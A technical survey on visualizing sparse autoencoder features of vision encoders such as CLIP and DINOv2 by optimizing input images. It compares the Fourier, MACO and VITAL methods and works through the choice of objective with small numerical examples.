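# Visualizing sparse autoencoder features of vision and vision-language models by optimizing input images

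## Neurons, dictionary features and the images that maximize them

Feature visualization is a group of techniques for finding out what a part of an image-recognition network detects. The best-known technique starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. The resulting picture is a clue to what that part responds to. Early work usually targeted a single neuron, and some of the pictures were jumbles of unrelated things. Researchers now also apply this technique to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites the activity of the first one as a sum of a few learned components. These components can be expected to give better pictures because of how a vision network stores what it has found in an image.

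### From an image to vectors

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors that other programs can compare, search or classify. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a design that many encoders share. It cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix maps each patch's pixels to a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base-sized model and 1,024 or 1,280 in the larger ones. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and the result is called a patch token. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image.

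Twelve or more layers then update all these vectors. In each layer, an attention step mixes information across tokens, and a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image. Each patch token still corresponds to one square, but through attention its vector also depends on the rest of the image. Researchers visualizing a feature have to choose which tokens to read it from, because a feature has a location in the image when read from patch tokens but not when read from the class token.

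Much of the early work on feature visualization used InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. It is a convolutional network, an older design that applies the same small learned filters at every position. Each layer therefore produces one vector per position, and a channel consists of the values of one coordinate across all positions. In this literature, "neuron" often means a whole channel.

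What an encoder learns depends on its training. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI, learned from 400 million images that came with text from the internet. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and a linear map takes the output of each into a shared space. In training, the model receives a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, for all $N \times N$ combinations. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a learned scale, then image $i$ contributes the loss

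$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

which is small only when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the others. Each text contributes the same kind of loss over the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong texts to stay away from. After training, one can compare a photograph with any phrase by the angle between their two vectors. The comparison holds for the final, shared space, and the vectors inside the image encoder have no such direct translation into words.

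DINOv2, another much-studied encoder, learned from images without text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both CLIP and DINOv2. They found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The comparison was made by eye and covers only a few features, but it suggests that a method that produces good images for one encoder may find quite different features to visualize in another.

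### Neurons that respond to several things

Each coordinate of a layer's activation vector is a neuron. Many neurons have a plain meaning, but polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of content. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. Its optimized images in *Feature Visualization* (2017) show cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the explanation that the unit detects a hidden property shared by cars and cats, because the optimized images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items.

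Olah and colleagues also traced how one such mixture forms. Layer mixed4c of the same network has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

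Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea a geometric form. Suppose each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions present, each scaled by its strength:

$$h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use those extra directions to represent more features, but this causes interference, in which one active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active as well. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network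 kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues point out that there is reason to expect neurons to line up with features only where the network treats coordinates individually, as an MLP does when it applies a nonlinear function to each one. Nothing singles out the coordinate axes in a transformer's residual stream, so rotating them all would give an equivalent model. A residual stream coordinate is therefore a weaker baseline for comparison with a dictionary feature than an MLP neuron is.

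The other qualification is that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed. Its example is a language model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors a neuron that fires for two. Its activation is then identical for both kinds, and no later analysis of that layer could distinguish them.

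### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one would like a list of them. In 2017 there was no good way to get one. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions in activation space often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do, and that its authors had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". A sparse autoencoder makes the selection by learning from data. It takes an activation vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, computes a longer code $z$ of $n$ numbers, and rebuilds $h$ from the code. In the version that Stevens and colleagues apply to vision transformers, which follows Bricken and colleagues,

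$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, or biases. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the code $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a dictionary feature. The code is much longer than the vector it encodes. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for a CLIP model whose tokens have 768 numbers, and the SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 8,192 features for patch vectors of the same size.

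The L1 penalty has a side effect. It lowers every active value, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore drop it and keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and $k$ directly sets the number of active features. On the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity. For image embeddings, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a close variant with an encoder bias and a ReLU before the TopK step. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) leaves out the nonlinearity, so a feature can take negative as well as positive values, and the image that maximizes it shows only what its positive values represent.

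Neither loss rewards features that a person can understand. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active entry could reconstruct every vector perfectly and reveal no structure. The claim that SAE features tend to be monosemantic is empirical, and researchers have since tried to measure how well it holds. Training can also leave many features dead, which means they never activate on data. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, and that 7% died in their largest SAE with them. A dead feature has no top-activating images, but optimizing an image against its encoder weights will still produce a picture.

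A dictionary feature has two sets of weights: the encoder row $w_i$, one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how active the feature is, and the decoder direction $d_i$, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines a feature as this pair, with the encoder half reading from the network and the decoder half writing to it. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues and wrote a comment published with it, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two halves. Nanda's explanation is that the decoder approximates the feature's true direction, while the encoder uses the direction that best detects the feature with the least interference from similar ones. The measurements in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) are consistent with this: the closer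 a feature's decoder direction is to another feature's, the less its encoder weights align with its own decoder direction.

### Searching for the image

Activation maximization treats the image $x$ as the thing to be learned and leaves the network's weights alone. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the task in a form equivalent to

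$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Starting from noise, the procedure computes how a small change in each pixel would change the objective, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until the activation is high enough or a fixed number of steps has passed.

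For a neuron, $a(x)$ is one coordinate of $h(x)$, the activation vector that the encoder computes from the image. For a dictionary feature the usual choice is the value the SAE computes just before its nonlinearity,

$$a(x) = w_i \cdot \big(h(x) - b_{\text{dec}}\big) + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the feature's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$. There is a practical reason to stop before the ReLU or TopK step. Where that step outputs zero, small changes to the image have no effect on it, and an optimizer that starts from an image on which the feature is silent would have no slope to follow. One can also maximize $d_i \cdot h(x)$, the overlap with the decoder direction, which is a different objective and can lead to a different picture. Apart from the choice of direction the search is the same for all of these. A neuron is the case in which the direction runs along a coordinate axis.

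Without the penalty $R$, optimization can produce images that people don't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show one made for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, which the network labels a bell pepper but which looks like high-frequency noise to a person. One common remedy penalizes total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can accumulate. Later methods work on an image's Fourier components, in some cases on their phases alone. All of these are image priors. *Feature Visualization* points out that a strong prior gives realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

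Flovik optimizes an input image to maximize an SAE feature of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier that Flovik fine-tuned on ten classes of object. The SAE takes its input from the last layer before classification. The objective includes total variation and a penalty on large pixel values, and each step applies random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image starts as noise, then develops round shapes, and then objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. This shows that the method can be applied to SAE features, but it is weak evidence that SAEs help, since "golf ball" is one of the ten classes the network had learned to tell apart.

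An image optimized to activate one unit can also strongly activate others. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to excite the output for "impala" too, sometimes more strongly, because the animals look alike. The objective rises with $a(x)$ and has no term that penalizes the activation of other units.

### An example in two dimensions

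A layer with two neurons can show how dictionary features differ from neurons. Suppose the network represents "curve" and "fur" by the unit vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). An image with only a curve produces (0.8, 0.6), and an image with both produces the sum, (1.6, 0).

Neuron 1's activation is the first coordinate, which is 0.8 for a curve, 0.8 for fur and 1.6 for both together. The neuron is polysemantic, and the image that maximizes it mixes curves and fur. Now suppose an SAE has learned both directions, with the encoder row (0.625, 0.833) for curve. On a curve, the curve feature's value is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.833 × 0.6 = 1. On fur, the two products cancel, so adding fur to a curve leaves the value at 1, and optimizing an image for this feature doesn't favor adding fur. Curve's decoder direction would be a worse objective because it overlaps with fur's, so its dot product with the activation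 vector rises from 1 to 1.28 when fur is added to the curve.

With two features in two dimensions, the encoder row can respond to its own feature and not at all to the other. A real dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the layer has dimensions. To reproduce this in the example, we add a third feature, "stripe", at (0, 1).

| Content of the image | Activation vector | Neuron 1 | Curve's decoder direction | Curve's encoder row |
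|---|---|---|---|---|
| curve | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| fur | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| curve and fur | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1 |
| stripe | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| curve and stripe | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.83 |

The row that ignores fur responds strongly to stripe, and no row that outputs 1 on a curve can ignore both. If such a row has second entry $b$, it outputs $1 - 1.2b$ on fur and $b$ on stripe, which cannot both be zero.

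Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out the general case. The leakage from feature $j$ into feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot d_j$, the dot product of feature $i$'s encoder row and feature $j$'s decoder direction. For any one set of active features with independent directions, an ideal encoder gives 1 on each feature's own direction and 0 on the others in the set. Different sets need different ideal encoders, but an SAE has only one encoder, so it can only approximate them. Their experiments on the language model Pythia-160M indicate that the approximation is good for pairs of features that are often and strongly active together, where leakage stays close to zero. Training puts less pressure on pairs that are seldom active together. Costa and Tolooshams did not optimize any inputs, but it seems clear that an optimizer can combine things that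 no photograph combines, and that training has done the least to limit leakage in those combinations.

The bias can hide such leakage completely on ordinary data. Costa and Tolooshams show that a bias can offset the average leakage into a feature, though not the leakage on each input. Suppose, in the example, that we multiply curve's encoder row by 6 and add a bias of −5. After the ReLU, the feature's activation is 1 on a curve and 0 on fur or a stripe. If every photograph in the dataset contains just one of the three, the feature is perfectly monosemantic on that dataset, and its top-activating images are all curves. But an image with both a curve and a stripe gives 6 × 1.83 − 5 ≈ 6, six times the activation of any photograph. The optimized image therefore contains a stripe as well as a curve, even though the feature never responds to stripes in the dataset.

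How much the optimizer mixes features depends on what limits it. A curve of double strength would read 7, so if the network let curves grow without bound, the optimizer would not need to mix in anything else. Stevens and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1 before they train the SAE, and under that limit mixing can raise the reading. Neuron 1 then does best on the vector (1, 0), an equal mixture of curve and fur. Curve's encoder row does best on (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.75 of curve plus 0.35 of stripe, and the rescaling and the bias do not move that optimum. The original row gives 1.04 for this vector and 1 for a pure curve. In this small case the dictionary feature gives a purer image than the neuron does, though the image is still a mixture. A real optimizer can also change only pixels, and there may be no image that produces the optimal vector.

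### Cleaner images, and what they can tell

The geometry gives some reason to expect cleaner images from dictionary features than from neurons, but it doesn't establish how much cleaner they are, if at all, in an encoder with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of features. A fair test would hold the network, layer, optimizer and image prior fixed and change only the direction being maximized. It would also have to measure separately whether an image is sharp and recognizable and whether it shows a single thing, because a sharp image can still show a cat's face beside a car.

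Another question is whether such an image can suggest a label for what a feature detects, or test a label proposed on other grounds. Olah and colleagues count optimized images as causal evidence, since everything in the picture is there because it made the unit fire more. A photograph can also contain things that don't affect the unit. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Stevens and colleagues object that optimized images can be unrealistic or misleading, and that they cannot show whether the feature they depict affects what the model does.

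The two-dimensional example supports both views. The picture contains stripes because they raise the feature's reading, so the causal claim is true. But someone who labelled the feature from that picture would write "striped curves", whereas a search through the photographs would turn up plain curves.

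## Optimizing a readable image for a feature in a deep vision encoder

Visualizing an SAE feature by optimizing an image requires a number to maximize, which the SAE provides, and a way to keep the image readable. Since 2017, researchers have worked mostly on readability, and they developed nearly all of their methods on the neurons and class outputs of image classifiers. Applying these methods to an SAE on CLIP or DINOv2 is mostly straightforward, but it requires several choices that don't arise for a class output.

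### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

*Feature Visualization* shows that gradient ascent on the pixels of an InceptionV1 input, without an image prior, fills the image with fine speckle that strongly activates the target neuron. If the optimization runs long enough, traces of what the neuron detects in photographs also appear, but the speckle dominates. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them.

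Part of the reason is probably the number of pixels. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value is on a scale from 0 to 1 and affects the activation with a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the activation, a change a person would barely notice, increases it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 30. These shifts don't have to form any shape, so the change that raises the activation fastest usually doesn't look like a picture of anything.

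The design of the network adds to this. Many convolutional networks apply some filters only at every second position or further apart, and pool small blocks of values into one. Passing backward through these steps can make the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern. A vision transformer has a similar step at the start, where one matrix maps each patch separately. This step doesn't link pixels across patch borders, so the gradient can change abruptly there.

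### Searching among waves

The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to describe the image by waves. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations, each with a complex number as its coefficient. The optimizer adjusts a grid of complex numbers $z$, and the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the fixed weights $w$ are larger for low frequencies than for high ones. Every image remains reachable, and the images with the highest activation are the same as before. The route to them is different. One step of gradient ascent on $z$ changes each wave in the image by an amount proportional to $w^2$ times the gradient for that wave. If $w$ is one divided by the frequency, a wave ten times as fine moves a hundred times as slowly. (The article used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the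 step for each coordinate, which brings the factor nearer to ten.) Broad shapes form early, and fine detail appears only where the gradient pushes for it consistently. A similar change of coordinates removes the correlation between the color channels.

It isn't clear whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also acts as an image prior. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not converged. But the change of coordinates seemed to reduce the speckle even without any other remedy.

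The second ingredient is random transformation. Before each of 2,560 steps, the procedure shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. With $\tau$ for a random transformation, the objective is now an average:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z))\big)\big]$$

This method works well on InceptionV1 but fails on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs, a gap that did not occur with the older networks LeNet and VGG. Adding more transformations did not help. They tentatively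 suggest that the weights $w$ only slow the growth of high frequencies, which still end up in the image when the network is deep enough.

### Keeping the magnitude and optimizing the phase

If slowing the high frequencies isn't enough, one can take their strength out of the optimizer's hands. This is the idea of MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization, the method that Fel and colleagues propose. A Fourier coefficient $z = a + ib$ can also be written in polar form,

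$$z = r e^{i\varphi}$$

where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests lie. The older method changes both. MACO computes the magnitudes once, as an average over the photographs in ImageNet, and never changes them:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Only the phases remain to be found:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad x^{*} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^{*}})$$

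Fixing the magnitudes and optimizing only the phases halves the number of variables and removes the penalty $R$ and its weight $\lambda$, because every candidate image already has the spectrum of an average photograph. The method optimizes phase rather than magnitude because experiments on human perception found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. An edge, for instance, forms where the crests and slopes of many waves line up, so shifting the waves out of alignment destroys it even if each keeps its magnitude.

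The magnitudes that MACO fixes determine the sum of the squared pixel values, so the optimizer can't raise an activation by raising the contrast of the whole image. They also determine how strongly pixels a given distance apart correlate, averaged over the image, but not where anything appears. The constraint rules out some images, such as one containing only evenly spaced stripes, which has nearly all its energy at one frequency and its multiples. When MACO optimizes an image for a unit that detects such stripes, the image must still include the energy at all the other frequencies, whether or not the unit responds to it.

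MACO uses only two random transformations. One adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value. The other crops the image, keeping about a quarter of it on average, and resizes the crop for the network. The cropping probably explains a common flaw of MACO images, the repetition of the same motif. The network receives a different crop at each step, so a motif that appears only once is often outside it.

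A transparency map helps the viewer ignore filler. To compute the gradient for the phases, the chain rule needs the gradient for the pixels first:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}$$

The optimization already computes the pixel gradient at every step. Fel and colleagues average this gradient over the whole run and make the image transparent where the average is weak. The transparency only affects how the image is displayed, not the optimization.

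### How well MACO does

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and pixel optimization, both using ten transformations. They tested two vision transformers (ViT and FlexiViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2), and each method made one image for each of 500 class outputs. MACO images were closer to real photographs of the class on both measures, and other classifiers recognized them more often. Six networks assigned 48% to 84% of the MACO images made for ViT to the intended class, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier images.

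The most informative result is an experiment on FlexiViT that removes parts of each method. FID, a standard metric, measures how far the optimized images are from photographs by comparing another network's representations of the two sets. The last column shows the value of the class output that the optimizer was raising.

| Method | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | Class output |
|---|---|---|
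| Fourier, no transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |
| MACO, no transformations | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| MACO, noise only | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| MACO, noise and crops | 208.1 | 5.05 |

Without transformations, fixing the magnitude doesn't bring the images closer to photographs by this measure. It helps only with crops, which improve MACO's results much more than transformations improve the Fourier method's. But as MACO's images get closer to photographs, the class output in the table falls from 11.7 to about 5.

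In a study with 174 participants, people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy activated a class output more. Some participants also saw MACO images of the output, some saw Fourier images, and some saw no visualization. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 with the transparency map and 2.5 without it, a difference that was not significant. Fourier images gave no significant improvement over no visualization. The vision transformer was harder to predict than either of the two convolutional networks. The study is good evidence that MACO images carry usable information about a network, but it tested only class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", for which a readable image is easy to judge.

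### From class outputs to directions

Fel and colleagues also applied MACO to directions in activation space from CRAFT, a method that factors a layer's activations into a small set of non-negative components called concepts. A public website shows a ResNet50's most important concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a MACO image and the best-matching photograph crops for each concept. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) treats this kind of concept extraction as dictionary learning, which also includes SAEs, so the image optimization changes little when a dictionary feature replaces a CRAFT concept.

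The objective for concepts rewards alignment between the activation vector and the concept's direction, whereas the usual SAE objective rewards the size of one value. This difference alone can make two visualizations of the same direction differ. If alignment is measured by the cosine, extra content lowers an image's score. In the two-dimensional example, adding fur to a curve raised the dot product with the curve feature's decoder direction from 1 to 1.28 but lowered the cosine from 1 to 0.8. A cosine objective therefore favors an image with the curve alone, though it does not distinguish a strong curve from a faint one.

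### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images to which the unit responds, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. For a class output, the real images are 50 random training images of the class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 crops of training images that activate the neuron most, with at most one crop per image.

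The matching works channel by channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, with values 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 in the current image and 2, 0, 1 and 0 in a reference image. VITAL sorts the reference values into 0, 0, 1, 2 and hands them out by rank. The position with the lowest value in the current image gets the lowest reference value as its target, and so on up, which gives the targets 0, 2, 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference,

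$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(0.1^2 + 1.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.5^2\big) = 0.39$$

and the optimizer changes the pixels to reduce it. With several references, VITAL first averages their sorted values. The procedure leaves open where in the image a strong response should occur, but it does settle how many positions should have one. If photographs of a dog contain one dog's face, an image with twelve faces has too many high values and a high loss. This is how the method avoids repeated motifs. The full loss adds up several layers, together with small penalties on total variation and on large pixel values.

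Matching everything in the reference images would also reproduce things that have no effect on the unit. For example, many reference crops for a neuron that detects an animal's ear also contain grass, which activates the grass channels. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. The grass channels get scores near zero, so they have almost no effect on the match. The scores are computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the unit's activation and distributes it backward, layer by layer, over the values that contributed to it.

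For a direction instead of a neuron, only the start of this backward pass changes. In each reference image, the method finds the position where the activation vector has the highest cosine similarity with the direction, and uses the direction as the initial relevance there. Görgün and colleagues show this for CRAFT concepts in a ResNet50. For the class "rabbit", the top five concepts include the face, the ears and the fur, but also grass. A dictionary feature could replace the concept. In a vision transformer, however, the relevance scores also have to pass backward through attention. Görgün and colleagues list a relevance method designed for transformers, and an extension to CLIP, as future work.

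VITAL's images for class outputs are much easier to recognize than MACO's. Görgün and colleagues used a CLIP model to classify images made for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. It correctly classified 68% of the VITAL images, 4% of the MACO images and 65% of real photographs. By this test, the VITAL images are slightly more typical of their classes than photographs are.

The VITAL paper also reports a three-part study with 58 participants. Participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of inner neurons matched the crops that activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. In the first two parts, VITAL got roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods. In the third, descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class, by more than 0.2 in median similarity as measured by a text encoder. These descriptions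 are the strongest evidence, because nothing on the screen revealed the answer. The second part is close to circular, because participants compared the image with crops that strongly activate the neuron, and VITAL had built the image to match the activations of such crops.

Another study, with 42 participants, used the task with covered photographs. For nine inner neurons of a ResNet50, people chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL images, 89% with MACO images and 87% with Fourier images. The differences are small, and the study compared the methods only with each other. In a pilot for the MACO study, people who saw no visualization chose correctly 83% of the time in an easier version of this task.

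Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly 90 inner neurons respond to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. In a random pairing of a synthetic image with one of those photographs, the synthetic image activated the neuron more strongly about 26% of the time for MACO, 31% for Fourier and 56% for VITAL. Surprisingly, the MACO and Fourier images usually activated a neuron less than these photographs did, even though they were optimized to maximize its activation. A likely reason is that the optimizer raised the average response to noisy crops, while the comparison used the finished image.

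MACO also did far worse in this comparison than in its own benchmark. Here, the ResNet50 that the class images were made for assigned only 29% of them to the intended class. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, six other networks recognized 82% to 97% of the images made for ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks, software and image sizes, and changing the size alone, from 224 to 1,024 pixels, lowered the 29% to 2%. An unrecognizable MACO image may therefore be due to the settings rather than the feature. Before interpreting the finished image, it is worth running it through the encoder and comparing how strongly it activates the feature with how strongly the top-activating images do.

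Speed matters when a dictionary has thousands of entries. VITAL takes about 40 seconds for a class image and 2 to 3 minutes for an inner neuron, while MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per image. At those speeds, optimizing one image for each of the 24,576 features in the CLIP dictionary of Stevens and colleagues, one after another, would take about a week with MACO and about six weeks with VITAL.

### What to maximize in a sparse autoencoder

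A class output is a single number for the whole image, but a dictionary feature in a vision transformer has a value at each token, both before and after the sparsity step. Let $p_t(x)$ be the value before that step at token $t$. The value after a TopK step has zero gradient wherever the feature is inactive, and whether this hinders optimization depends on $k$. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, $k = 10$ and an image of 256 patches, an average feature is active at 256 × 10 / 16,000 = 0.16 patches per image, so most starting images provide no gradient. If $k$ is a tenth of the dictionary size, the same feature is active at about 26 patches and optimization can usually begin. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) applies MACO to a dictionary shared by three encoders and uses the value after TopK in its objective.

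Maximizing $p_t(x)$ works even when the feature starts out inactive, but a high $p_t(x)$ doesn't guarantee that the feature ends up active, because $k$ other features may have even higher values. It's therefore worth running the finished image through the complete SAE to check that the feature is selected. The BatchTopK variant selects the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so if the batch consists of crops of the image being optimized, whether a feature is selected in one crop depends on the others. In notes on SAE code, Stevens points out that this variant needs a learned threshold at inference to prevent such effects. A fixed threshold, or the value before selection, gives a target that doesn't depend on the batch.

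The objective must also combine the values from 256 patches into one number. Averaging $p_t(x)$ works poorly because the optimizer can raise the average through patches where the feature is silent. Suppose a feature has the value 5 at one patch and −2 at the other 255. Raising all the silent patches to −1.9 changes nothing in the code after a ReLU, yet it adds as much to the average as raising the active patch from 5 to 30.5. The optimizer will therefore mostly change the background. Applying the ReLU before averaging prevents this, but the gradient is then zero if the feature starts out silent at every patch. Maximizing the largest $p_t(x)$ among the patches avoids both problems, though each step then follows only one patch.

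Averaging a feature's activation over all patches also favors images that repeat the feature everywhere, which suits textures better than objects. In the TopK SAEs of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), features from early layers are often active at only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. For these features, maximizing the average favors images unlike those that activate them in practice.

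Measuring the feature's activation at one chosen patch is closer to how the feature behaves, but the optimizer should still be able to change the whole image, because attention brings in information from other patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) demonstrates this on CLIP. One feature is active at an open mouth, and the researchers had to trace which patches cause the activation to find that it also needs eyes and a nose. An optimizer that can change the whole image can draw the eyes and nose wherever they help. MACO tends to repeat the motif even for a single-patch target, because its crops put different parts of the picture at the chosen patch each time.

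The choice between the class token and the patch tokens depends on how the SAE was trained, because an encoder row is only known to work on the kind of vector the SAE was trained on. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* includes CLIP SAEs that cover all 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), so one can maximize the same feature at either kind of token. It also reports that tokens near the edge are easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, where the main object usually is. The SAE therefore misses more of the activation in the middle, which is also the most natural place for the target patch.

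### What the published code does

The necessary code is public, but users have to combine it themselves. Horama, the PyTorch code for MACO, accepts any function that turns images into a single number, including one that reads a neuron or a direction. By default, it makes an image 1,000 pixels wide in 1,000 steps and passes six noisy crops to the network at each step. Users choose the SAE value and token in the function they write. The Kempner Institute's *TopK SAE* page documents an encoder in the Overcomplete library that returns the values both before and after the ReLU and TopK steps. The library's BatchTopK version also returns both, and either can serve as the target. In May 2026, Overcomplete still listed its notebook on visualizing concepts by optimization as "coming soon."

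saev, the code that Stevens maintains for SAEs on vision transformers, takes another route. It finds the patches in real images where a feature is most active and colors them by activation. Its documentation calls more advanced visualizations possible and valuable, but excludes any that do not work for every combination of SAE and dataset. Görgün and colleagues have released the code for VITAL too. Using it for a dictionary feature in CLIP would take more work, because of the relevance scores.

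### What a strong image prior costs

All these methods make the image clearer by adding information that does not come from the unit. *Feature Visualization* places them on a scale from no prior, which gives noise, to searching a dataset, which gives real photographs with all their accidental correlations.

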